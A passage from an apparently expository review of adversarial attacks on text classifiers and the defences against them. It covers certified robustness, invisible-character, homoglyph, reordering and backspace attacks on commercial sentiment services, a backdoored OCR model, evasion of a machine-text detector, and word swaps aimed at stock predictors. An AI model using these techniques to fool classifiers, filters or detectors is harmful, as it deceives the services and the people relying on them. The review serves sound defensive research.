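where $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original text encoder, $f_\theta$ is the one in training, and $S_i'$ is an altered version of the text $S_i$. The new encoder thus learns to give the altered text nearly the same vector that the old one gave the original. It needs no labels. The final version also excluded edits that created new English words, as HotFlip had done.

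The next table compares the training attacks on a small CLIP model after one pass through the training data. The test was to sort AG's News items by topic, with Charmer making one edit.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one edit | Seconds per 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer-Fast | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, 50 positions | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
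| LEAF, 20 positions | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

The attack that required less computation was almost as useful for training as the more thorough one. With a larger CLIP model, LEAF raised accuracy after one edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Random edits alone accounted for about half of this gain. Although the model's training had included only one edit, it also remained more accurate than the versions without LEAF when Charmer could make up to five.

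These results suggest that character-level adversarial training may be practical, but they concern news topics rather than sentiment. They also aren't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap and both used Charmer to measure robustness.

In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a faster version of Charmer that mixes the vectors of all the candidate texts and adjusts the mixture with gradients. On SST-2, it succeeded on 97.52% of the sentences instead of 100% and needed 2.68 edits instead of 1.47. In *OSCR-Attack*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also replace the discrete choice with a continuous one, but they optimise several insertions at once. On three open language models, they report success rates up to 21.45 percentage points higher than recent attacks, and speeds up to 3.66 times as high.

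A model trained to resist Charmer may therefore still be vulnerable to a better search. The alternative is to prove that no edit within a limit can change the label, but such proofs so far cover far fewer texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports a certified accuracy on AG's News of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

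## Classifiers with a proof against small edits

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a character-level sentiment classifier on HotFlip's edits. When HotFlip could replace up to three letters in each SST sentence, accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 74.9%. The researchers then tried every replacement their rules allowed. The classifier labelled all the altered versions correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences, so HotFlip had missed a damaging edit for about half of the test set. In one sentence where HotFlip failed, "you've seen them a million times", changing "seen" to "sern" turned the label from negative to positive.

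Checking every version of a sentence was possible because each letter could change only into one neighbouring key. That sentence has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions with one, two or three replacements. The highest count for any SST sentence was about 1.4 million, and with four replacements the check was no longer feasible. A certificate replaces this check with a proof that covers all the allowed edits at once. If the proof succeeds, the sentence is safe, though the proof may also fail for some safe sentences.

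### Interval bounds

The proof that Huang and colleagues used is called interval bound propagation. For each number inside the network, it computes the lowest and highest values that any allowed edit could produce. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, and the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the outputs lie between

$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b \quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b,$$

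where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. The lower bound combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, $x_1$ between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. It computes their difference and their sum, then replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU. The next layer computes the margin, which is the right label's score minus the wrong label's.

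| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1=x_1-x_2$ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| $h_1$ after ReLU | 0 | 2 |
| $h_2=x_1+x_2$ (ReLU changes nothing) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Margin $=h_2-h_1+1.5$ | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 0 + 1.5 = 5.5 |

The margin can't fall below 0.5, so no allowed edit changes the label. This bound is lower than the true minimum of 1.5 because it combines the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$, which can't occur together. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the computed minimum would be −0.5 and the proof would fail, even though no allowed edit would change the label. The gap between the computed and true minimums tends to grow with each layer.

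Huang and colleagues get the first intervals by running the first layer on every version of the sentence with one replacement and recording the lowest and highest value of each output. For up to three replacements, they triple the shift that each single replacement causes. This is enough because the sum of three shifts is the average of the three tripled shifts. Each first-layer output is a weighted sum, so its value for an average lies between its lowest and highest values for the items averaged.

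With ordinary training, the intervals are too wide to prove much. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained the model on its worst case, in which the right label gets its lowest possible score and the wrong label gets its highest.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every allowed edit is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random replacements | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
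| With HotFlip replacements | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Interval training lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points and nearly eliminated the damage from these edits. According to Huang and colleagues, the bounds certified about as many sentences as the exhaustive check. But the guarantee covers only one neighbouring key per letter, so it doesn't apply to "terr.ible" or "aw ful". The model also had only one convolutional layer, which reads the text through a short sliding window.

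### Limiting what one edit can do

Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, while interval bounds need a fixed number of inputs. LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2025, instead limits how far one edit of any kind can move the margin. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, written $G$. If $g(S)$ is the margin on the original text, then for every other text $S'$

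$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S'),$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the edit distance. The label is therefore safe for at least $\lfloor g(S)/G\rfloor$ edits, the certified radius.

Suppose one edit can change the margin by at most 0.9 and the margin is 2.3. Two edits can lower it by at most 1.8, which leaves 0.5, so they can't change the label. Three edits could lower it by up to 2.7, which might be enough to change the label, though the calculation doesn't show that three such edits exist.

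With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own margin. In the earlier example of an angry message, anger led sadness by 0.7 and joy by 2.4. If one edit can again change each margin by at most 0.9, a single edit might change the label to sadness, but two edits can't change it to joy. The message therefore has a certified radius of zero against an untargeted attack and two against an attack that targets joy.

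LipsLev calculates $G$ by multiplying one constant per layer. The constant for the first layer, which turns characters into vectors, is the larger of two values. One is the length of the longest vector, since an edit could insert or delete that character, and the other is the greatest distance between two vectors, since an edit could replace one character with the other. The convolution's constant is the sum of one character's effects on every window that contains it. The last constant measures how differently the two labels weigh the result. For example, if the constants were 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2, $G$ would be 0.9.

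An SST-2 model trained in the ordinary way had 89.0% clean accuracy, but its constant was about 2,850, too large for LipsLev to certify any of its labels. Penalising large constants during training didn't solve the problem. The strongest penalty produced 55.7% certified accuracy, but only because the model gave almost every sentence the same label, and its clean accuracy was 56.2%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, so that one edit can move the margin by at most 1.

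For each dataset, they trained three versions that measure the length of a vector in different ways. The table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Every single edit tried | Certified, two edits | Under Charmer, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 18.69% | 45.22% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 31.37% | 67.43% | 5.90% | 59.77% |
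| AG's News | 74.80% | 38.80% | 62.07% | 13.93% | 46.47% |

On SST-2, the model withstood any one edit on 45% of the sentences, but LipsLev could prove this for only 19%. For two edits, the true share lies between the certified 1.83% and the 26.11% that withstood Charmer's attack.

The model is also weak. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 is about the same as the accuracy that BERT, trained on Charmer's edits, kept under a one-edit attack. BERT's accuracy under attack is not backed by a proof, but a user who expects few attacks would probably prefer BERT.

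LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It needs one pass through the network, which takes about 5 milliseconds for an IMDB review, while trying every possible single edit took 130 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also adapted interval bounds to insertions and deletions. For one edit, interval bounds certified more SST-2 sentences than LipsLev did, 33.94% against 14.68% in one version, but they took longer than trying all the edits and couldn't handle two edits.

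Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. The SST-2 sentences that LipsLev certified averaged 127 characters, while those it didn't certify averaged 98. Adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers, the family that includes BERT and current chat models. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its tokenizer would need its own bound. Transformers that read single characters instead of using a tokenizer tend to classify poorly. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still describes this work as a first step for text.

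### Voting on texts with deleted words

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it uses only the labels the classifier returns. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version for edit distance that deletes random parts of the input, and *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted it to text. *CERT-ED* makes many copies of a text, deletes each word with a probability of, say, 90%, classifies what remains of each copy and returns the most frequent label.

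If an attacker replaces one word, 90% of the copies lose that word anyway and are the same as before. At most 10% of the votes can change. If the attacker replaces $r$ words, a share $0.9^r$ of the copies loses all of them. The leading label can lose at most $1-0.9^r$ of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so the label is safe while the lead is greater than

$$2(1-0.9^r).$$

If 80% of the votes are for "negative" and 20% for "positive", "negative" leads by 60 points. Three replacements can reduce that lead by at most 54 points and four can reduce it by up to 69, so the certified radius is three words. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only six words.

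The guarantee is statistical because no program can classify every possible copy. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the vote and another 4,000 to estimate the winning label's lead, so each text required 5,000 runs of the model. At their confidence level of 95%, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. It applies to the voting classifier rather than to the model inside it.

They tested this with RoBERTa on IMDB reviews and compared it with RanMASK, an earlier method that masks words instead of deleting them. RanMASK's guarantee covers only replacements, so it doesn't hold if an attacker inserts even one word.

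| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 93.47% | – |
| With 90% of words masked | 86.87% | 2 words |
| With 90% of words deleted | 88.26% | 2 words |

These radii are measured in words, while LipsLev's are measured in characters. A misspelled word counts as one replacement, however many of its letters are wrong. Inserting a space, as in "aw ful", replaces one word and adds another, so it counts as two edits. A radius of two words therefore covers every single-character edit, as well as any number of misspelled letters within two words. So for at least half of the IMDB reviews, no single-character edit could change the label, apart from the statistical error. This is much better than LipsLev's result on the same dataset.

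Short texts are harder because deleting 90% of the words leaves about 23 in a 231-word review but only two in a 20-word sentence. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore raise the deletion rate for longer texts. Over four datasets, including Yelp and IMDB reviews, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with the earlier methods and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. They also report that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about five more words in the radius, because each additional word multiplies the number of texts by a few million.

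Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied random deletion to their own character-level models. It certified slightly more SST-2 sentences than LipsLev but far fewer news items. This comparison probably understates what deletion can do, because their models, unlike the CERT-ED models, hadn't been trained on texts with deletions.

### Certificates for larger models

Recent methods for large language models give weaker guarantees. *CluCERT* (2025) also uses smoothing, but it counts changed tokens position by position, so its guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions. If the tokens are subwords, even one misspelling could exceed a small certified radius, because it can change how the tokenizer splits the word. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, character edits disturbed the token sequence at least six times as much as word edits at the same noise level. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness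 in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes to a prompt, such as scattered invisible characters. That guarantee doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses where to make the changes.

For insertions, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a substitute for the CERT-ED certificate that requires less computation.

### Edits and errors that no certificate covers

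An attacker can make more edits than the certified radius allows. Huang and colleagues ran DeepWordBug, which may misspell many words, against their IMDB classifier, and accuracy fell from 87.9% to 49.9%. RoBERTa alone fell from 94.8% to 30.0%, so the vote helped, but the proof did not cover the reviews that the attack changed.

An attacker can also make changes that the proof doesn't cover. LipsLev's alphabet contains the characters that occur in its dataset, so the guarantee excludes a character from another script, or an invisible one, unless the cleaning step first removes it or converts it to a character in the alphabet. A complete paraphrase is usually not covered either, because it exceeds any practical limit on edits.

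A certified label can still be wrong. The deletion classifier mislabels about 12% of unaltered IMDB reviews, and its votes on some of these may be lopsided enough to certify the wrong label. Such cases don't count toward certified accuracy, but a user who sees only a large radius for one review can't tell whether its label is correct.

A certificate can guarantee that a classifier mislabels the altered text. The word-level proof covers replacing any word with any other, including "terrible" with "wonderful", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective. Keeping the label after such a change is reasonable in a long review with many other complaints, but a classifier that labels "The film was terrible" negative with a certified radius of one word would also have to label "The film was wonderful" negative.

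## Invisible and look-alike characters against commercial sentiment and emotion services

Most of the attacks described so far leave misspellings that a reader could notice. Two studies in 2021 instead used Unicode characters that are invisible or look the same as ordinary letters, changing a classifier's output while leaving the displayed text the same or nearly so. Pajola and Conti put invisible characters into negative words and submitted the texts to services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) also used look-alike letters and control characters, and one of its targets was an openly available emotion classifier.

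### Four ways to process "I hate this album"

The best-known zero-width character is the zero-width space, which marks a place where software may break a line. Pajola and Conti list 24 characters that take no visible space. Criminals had already used zero-width characters to get phishing links past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365, as the security company Avanan found in late 2018.

Pajola and Conti give the example of "I hate this album" with an invisible character after the "h", "a" and "t" of "hate". The sentence looks unchanged, but the model's input depends on how the system divides text into units and how it handles unknown ones.

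| Units | Treatment of unknown units | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Replaces them with the unknown token | I, (unknown), this, album |
| Words | Drops them | I, this, album |
| Characters | Replaces them with the unknown token | For "hate": h, (unknown), a, (unknown), t, (unknown), e |
| Characters | Drops them | For "hate": h, a, t, e |

Both word-based systems lose "hate", just as the toy classifier lost "terrible" when it became "terr.ible". If every word contained an invisible character, the system that drops unknown words would receive an empty text. The character-based system with an unknown token still receives all four letters, with unknown tokens between them. The character-based system that drops unknown characters receives the original sentence, so the attack has no effect.

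Since readers can't see the inserted characters, the attacker can add as many as they like. Other attacks limit the number of edits to keep misspelled text readable, but invisible insertions don't need a limit for that reason.

### The controlled test on tweets

Pajola and Conti's program looks up each word in VADER, a free sentiment analyser, and alters the words that VADER rates as negative, without ever querying the classifier it attacks. One version puts a single zero-width space in the middle of each negative word, and the other puts one between every pair of adjacent letters.

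They first tried this on six classifiers they had trained on Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million positive and negative tweets. The test used about 75,000 negative tweets containing at least one word the program could alter. The last three columns show the percentage of these tweets that each classifier labelled positive.

| Classifier | Units | Unknown units | Clean accuracy | Original | One insertion per word | Insertions throughout |
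|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Runs of 1–5 characters | Drops | 77.2% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Linear | Runs of 1–3 words | Drops | 73.2% | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Recurrent | Characters | Drops | 81.5% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Recurrent | Characters | Unknown token | 82.4% | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Recurrent | Words | Drops | 84.3% | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Recurrent | Words | Unknown token | 84.4% | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

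Pajola and Conti call these figures success percentages, and all of them are below 40%. The figures include tweets that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Without those tweets, the attack success rate against either word-level network was about 33%, assuming that no tweet changed from positive to negative. One reason for the low rates, according to Pajola and Conti, is that a tweet's sentiment can depend on a sequence of words rather than on single negative ones. Another is probably that VADER's choice of words isn't tailored to the target classifier, whereas DeepWordBug and TextBugger measure which words matter to the classifier they attack.

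A single insertion was enough against the word-level networks, because the altered word no longer matches their vocabulary. Each further insertion added noise to the input of the character-level network with an unknown token and raised that network's error rate.

The attack failed completely against the character-level network that drops unknown characters. The network's error rate fell from 5.3% to 3.7%, although its input should have been unchanged. The rate was the same for one insertion and for many, so the invisible characters can't be the cause. The program also splits each tweet into words and rejoins them, which may have changed the spacing or punctuation.

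The linear classifier that uses runs of characters also drops runs outside its vocabulary, but its error rate still more than doubled because it forms the runs before dropping any. With an invisible character in the middle, "hate" still contains "ha" and "te" but no longer contains "hat", "ate" or "hate". Dropping unknown units therefore protects a classifier only if the system removes the invisible character before building its units.

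Pajola and Conti conclude that models with an unknown token are generally more vulnerable. Their figures support this for the character-level networks but not for the word-level ones, which did equally badly with and without the token.

### Negativity scores from four companies

For the commercial services, Pajola and Conti used tweets that an existing dataset labels as hateful. Of 1,430 such tweets, 1,094 contained a word that their program could alter. They submitted the originals and both altered versions to each company's sentiment service and recorded a negativity score, where 0 means no negativity and 1 means extreme negativity. These are the medians:

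| Service | Original | One insertion per word | Insertions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Three of the four services rated the text as much less negative, although it looked the same. Unlike in TextBugger, the attacker prepared the texts without querying any of the services. Two toxicity filters, from Google and Microsoft, were less affected. Their median scores fell from 0.95 to 0.83 and from 0.99 to 0.86, respectively, when characters were inserted throughout the word.

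The scores offer a clue to what went wrong. Google's median was the same for one insertion and for many, as expected if a single insertion erases a whole word. IBM's and Microsoft's medians fell further with more insertions. Pajola and Conti compare IBM's results with those of their character-level network that has an unknown token. But a subword tokenizer could produce the same pattern, because one insertion would split "hate" into "ha" and "te", and three would split it into single letters. Outsiders can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

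Amazon's service may have read text character by character and dropped unknown characters, as Pajola and Conti suspect, but a cleaning step before another kind of model would have had the same effect. Amazon's translation service did not have the same protection, since inserting invisible characters throughout the words changed its output. Neither mechanism would stop visible edits, such as the ordinary spaces that TextBugger had used against Amazon Comprehend.

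Medians alone don't show how many labels changed. If Microsoft's score was the probability of "negative" among three labels, even the median of 0.24 means that at least half of the tweets lost that label, since the most probable of three labels must have a probability of at least a third. Google's fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is harder to interpret. The study also covers only hateful tweets, which are unusually negative, and tests only attempts to make them seem less negative. Pajola and Conti acknowledge that their attack can weaken a label but can't choose the one that replaces it.

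### Changes in the emotions that IBM detected

IBM's Tone Analyzer returned a list of the emotions and other tones it detected in a text. Pajola and Conti compared its lists from before and after the attack, using the overlap measure that Abdukhamidov and colleagues later used for explanations. If the tool detects anger and sadness in the original tweet and only sadness in the altered one, the overlap is 1/2. If it detects sadness and joy in the altered tweet, the overlap is 1/3.

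Pajola and Conti left out 322 tweets in which the tool found no tone, leaving 772. The median overlap was 0.5 with one insertion per negative word and 0.33 with insertions throughout. About 40% of the tweets were unaffected, possibly because the altered words weren't needed to recognise the emotion.

This is the more direct evidence about emotion, and it comes from a commercial product. But the overlap doesn't show whether anger vanished or joy appeared, which would matter to anyone using such a tool to find angry customers. Some of the changes may also be in language tones rather than emotions, because the tool reported both.

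### Look-alikes, reordered letters and hidden deletions

Boucher and colleagues add three ways to make the stored text differ from the displayed text. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". Directional controls, which exist for scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew, can make software display letters out of their stored order. A backspace can hide the letter before it.

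The next table shows the word "bad" with each kind of change. The last column shows what remains after a cleaning step deletes all invisible and control characters.

| Change | Stored text | Displayed text | After deleting the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | b, zero-width space, a, d | bad | bad |
| Homoglyph | b, Cyrillic а, d | bad | b, Cyrillic а, d |
| Reordering | right-to-left control, d, a, b | bad | dab |
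| Deletion | b, x, backspace, a, d | bad | bxad |

Deleting the control characters restores the original text only when the attack inserted invisible characters. Reordering and deletion attacks then leave ordinary misspellings that the classifier receives but human readers don't see. The reorderings that Boucher and colleagues use swap two neighbouring letters, so "terrible" might become "terirble" after cleaning. Pruthi and colleagues had used the same kind of swap against BERT, but in a form visible to readers.

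Edit distance is a poor guide to how visible these attacks are. Boucher and colleagues count each exchange as one edit, but it requires ten control characters. Five exchanges are more than fifty edits by Levenshtein distance, far beyond the certified radius of any defence discussed so far, yet the reader sees no difference.

Some of these attacks are less practical than others. Most software leaves out deleted letters when a user copies text, so an attacker who relies on backspaces usually has to send the raw characters directly to the system. A font that displays a box for a zero-width character would also reveal the attack.

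### How the evolutionary search places the edits

Boucher and colleagues chose the edits with differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It starts with a population of candidates, combines them to make new ones and keeps whichever do better. Each candidate is a list of numbers that determines where the edits go and which characters they use.

The search starts with random candidates. In each round, every candidate faces a challenger. To build the challenger, the program picks three other candidates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

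$$\text{challenger}=a+F\,(b-c),$$

where $F$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. Usually only some of the numbers come from this formula, and the challenger copies the others from the candidate it faces. The program then applies both sets of edits to the text, runs the classifier on the results and keeps the better one.

Suppose an attacker wants an emotion classifier to label "The film was terrible" as joy and may replace one letter with a look-alike. Each candidate is then a position from 1 to 21, if we ignore the choice of look-alike. The current candidate is 3, the "e" of "The". The three others are 11, 20 and 12, and $F$ is 0.5. The challenger is

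$$11+0.5\times(20-12)=15,$$

which is the first "e" of "terrible". If the classifier's score for joy is 0.04 with the edit at position 3 and 0.31 with the edit at position 15 (invented scores), position 15 takes the place of position 3.

The subtraction makes sense only if nearby numbers tend to have similar effects. That is plausible for positions, because neighbouring letters often belong to the same word, but less plausible for the numbers that select a character from a list.

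Boucher and colleagues used 32 candidates and at most ten rounds, which requires classifying at most 352 texts if the program stores earlier scores. Charmer needed more than three times as many for one edit to a sentence of the same length. Boucher and colleagues expect more candidates or more rounds to produce better edits.

The search still works when the attacker sees only the final label. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, targeted attacks with five edits succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts when the attacker could see the model's scores, and 79.6% when only the label was visible. Without scores, the search has no guidance until it reaches the target label, so many different placements of the edits must have worked. Hiding the scores would therefore have done little to protect that model.

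### The test on an emotion classifier

Boucher and colleagues call one of their experiments sentiment analysis, but its labels are emotions. They attacked a DistilBERT model, a smaller version of BERT, that its developer had trained on the Emotion dataset, which has the labels sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. They targeted each of the six labels for each of the first 500 test texts, making 3,000 attempts for each combination of technique and number of edits.

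The most effective technique succeeded in 79.2% of attempts with five edits. Success rates for homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions rose with the number of edits. Invisible characters had no effect.

The 79.2% includes successes that required no attack. The classifier gives every text one of the six labels, so one target in six is the label the text already has, which produces a 16.7% success rate without any edits. If all of these cases remained successes, the attack worked in 75% of the other attempts. This is still a strong result, since the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong emotion, while most of the attacks in earlier sections accepted any wrong label.

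Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer probably ignored the invisible characters. BERT's standard tokenizer, which DistilBERT also uses, deletes zero-width and control characters during cleaning. That would also explain why the other control characters still worked, because cleaning deletes a backspace but leaves the letter it was meant to hide.

Models without this cleaning step did worse. In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, a model gave a score of 99.8% for contradiction between "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud." Adding five zero-width spaces to the first sentence cut that score to 0.3%. So a freely available tokenizer already had a protection that three large companies had left out of their sentiment services, judging by Pajola and Conti's results.

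Neither study asked readers whether they could see the changes. This omission matters little for zero-width characters, but look-alikes vary in how closely they match the characters they replace. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports an earlier attack with visually similar characters that substantially reduced the accuracy of language models but affected human readers only mildly or not at all.

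### Removing invisible characters

The simplest defence is to delete zero-width characters before the tokenizer runs. When Pajola and Conti did this, VADER's scores for the attacked tweets had the same distribution as its scores for the originals. They report the filter's results only for VADER, but the filter should work as well on other systems because it restores the original text exactly.

They also suggest classifying each text with and without the filter, since a large difference between the results would reveal an attack. This requires running the model a second time, and an attacker can learn nothing useful from the check unless the service discloses the result.

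The filter does almost no harm to English words. Sentences with emoji, however, can contain the characters it removes, though Pajola and Conti argue that normal English sentences don't. One of these characters, the zero-width joiner, combines several emoji into one. For instance, the face that exhales in relief or exasperation consists of an open-mouthed face, a joiner and a puff of air. Without the joiner, an emotion classifier receives a face that may suggest surprise, followed by an unrelated symbol. The mending heart similarly splits into a red heart and a bandage.

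Some languages use invisible characters in ordinary text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that software would otherwise connect. Persian writers use it between a verb and its prefix, so a filter that deletes it joins the two and may produce a word that the classifier doesn't know. Khmer writers don't put visible spaces between words, but they can mark the boundaries with zero-width spaces.

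A filter can avoid most of this damage by deleting a zero-width character only when it stands between two Latin letters. This repairs "hate" when a zero-width character splits it, and leaves emoji and Persian words intact. An attacker who writes in Persian could still exploit the exception. For systems that must keep these characters, Boucher and colleagues propose adding them to the vocabulary so that they no longer become unknown tokens. This helps only if the model has also learned in training that the characters don't change a word's meaning.

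The system should apply directional controls and backspaces rather than delete them, by putting the letters in their displayed order and removing the letters that a backspace hides. A service could also reject any text containing a backspace, because there are few legitimate reasons to submit one.

### Converting look-alikes

A developer who relies on Unicode normalisation alone to clean text would miss most of the attacks in this section. Normalisation turns decorated letters, such as a letter inside a circle, into plain ones because the Unicode standard defines them as versions of the same character. It doesn't change homoglyphs such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", because they belong to different alphabets. Its usual forms also keep zero-width spaces and joiners.

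Converting look-alikes requires a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that are meant to look identical and a longer one of characters that people easily confuse, but Boucher and colleagues consider compiling a complete table daunting because Unicode is so large. They tried to find look-alikes automatically by grouping images of the characters, and the groups resembled the official lists.

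A table that maps look-alike characters to the letters they imitate can be effective. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that a similar filter worked against AdvChar. But converting every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would corrupt Russian reviews. A safer rule converts only words that mix alphabets, since genuine words rarely do.

That rule also misses some attacks. All five letters of "happy" have Cyrillic look-alikes, so an attacker can write the whole word in Cyrillic without mixing alphabets within the word. To catch this, the filter would have to detect that a single Cyrillic word in an English sentence makes no sense in Russian. The rule also misses look-alikes from the same alphabet, such as a capital "I" for a small "l".

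In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) studies the problem in corpus linguistics, where researchers count and compare words in large text collections. He finds that emoji and homoglyphs distort how software splits a text, and he argues that preprocessing should keep the text faithful to its source. A sentiment service can store the original text and classify a cleaned copy.

### Reading the text from an image

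Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence that covers all four kinds of change. It draws the text as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and passes the result to the model. The model then receives roughly what a person would see and needs no retraining.

OCR was tested on 500 attacked sentences per technique, using an English-to-French translation system. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2% because it sometimes misread a letter.

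The test favoured the defence, since Boucher and colleagues had tuned the OCR program to the same font they used to draw the text. They didn't repeat the test with the emotion classifier, where a misread letter could do more harm than in translation because a single misspelling can change the label. OCR software that recognises only letters would also lose every emoji. Running OCR also adds computation to every message, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

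Attackers can target the OCR program itself. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. When an image contains a certain pattern, the backdoored program adds invisible characters to the text it produces. Filtering the text after OCR would remove these characters.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The more recent studies below show that these characters still work in some places, but none tests a commercial sentiment or emotion service. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that messages with invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS. An attacker could therefore use these characters in real customer messages.

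*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a homoglyph attack on a RoBERTa model that detects machine-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples escape detection. Replacing 20%, about 60 per text, let 41% escape, and replacing more did not change that rate. The paper attributes the evasion to rare or unknown tokens, but rare tokens are the likelier cause because RoBERTa's standard tokenizer can represent any character as bytes. The attack seems to have placed its replacements without searching for effective positions, which may be why it needed many more edits than Boucher and colleagues did against their emotion classifier.

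Large language models handle invisible characters better. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several times as many invisible characters as the text had visible ones, and many models still performed well. They found that the models tolerate text that the tokenizer has split into fragments. But a few well-placed characters might still change a particular label, even if a model performs well on average under heavy noise.

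According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular language models read many homoglyphs (look-alike characters) as the intended character but miss others. Google's Gemini, for example, failed to recognise one look-alike of the digit 7 that people can read easily. An attacker can ask a model about each candidate and use those it fails to recognise.

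Pajola and Conti informed all four companies of their findings, but their paper doesn't report any later tests. The medians therefore apply to the services as they were in 2021, and Google, IBM and Microsoft may have added a filter since.

Anyone with access to a classifier can now test it against these attacks with free software. TextAttack includes Boucher and colleagues' attack, which uses differential evolution and can target a chosen label. The language model testing tool garak generates prompts with invisible characters, look-alikes, and control characters that reorder or delete text.

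## Manipulated tweets and headlines in financial sentiment analysis

Some trading programs read news and social media posts as well as prices. A classifier scores each text as good or bad for a company, and the program combines the scores with a price forecast to decide whether to buy, hold or sell its stock. An attacker who can change one of the texts may therefore be able to change a trade.

A wrong label doesn't always change what a trading program does, because other texts about the company may outweigh the altered one, or the price forecast may decide the trade by itself. Even a changed trade doesn't always lose money. If a false label stops the program from buying a stock and the price falls the next day, the label has prevented a loss.

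### One changed word in a copied tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three neural networks that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The text affects the prediction directly, without a separate sentiment score. Because Twitter users can't edit each other's tweets, the attacker copies a tweet about the stock, changes a word and posts the copy as a quote tweet. The network receives both versions.

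In one example, a user wrote that details of a plan by the mining company BHP were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

The best-known attack that replaces whole words is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). Like TextBugger, it ranks words by deleting each one in turn, but it then replaces the highest-ranked words with others that have similar word vectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) compares it with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to predict substitutes that fit the context. With either attack, the attacker can filter the candidates, for example by requiring the same part of speech and a high similarity score.

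Replacing a word with a synonym can change the label because a classifier may have learned much less about one word than the other. Suppose the toy classifier gives "terrible" a weight of −3 but the rarer word "dire" only −0.3. With the bias of +0.5, "The film was dire" scores +0.2, so the classifier labels it positive.

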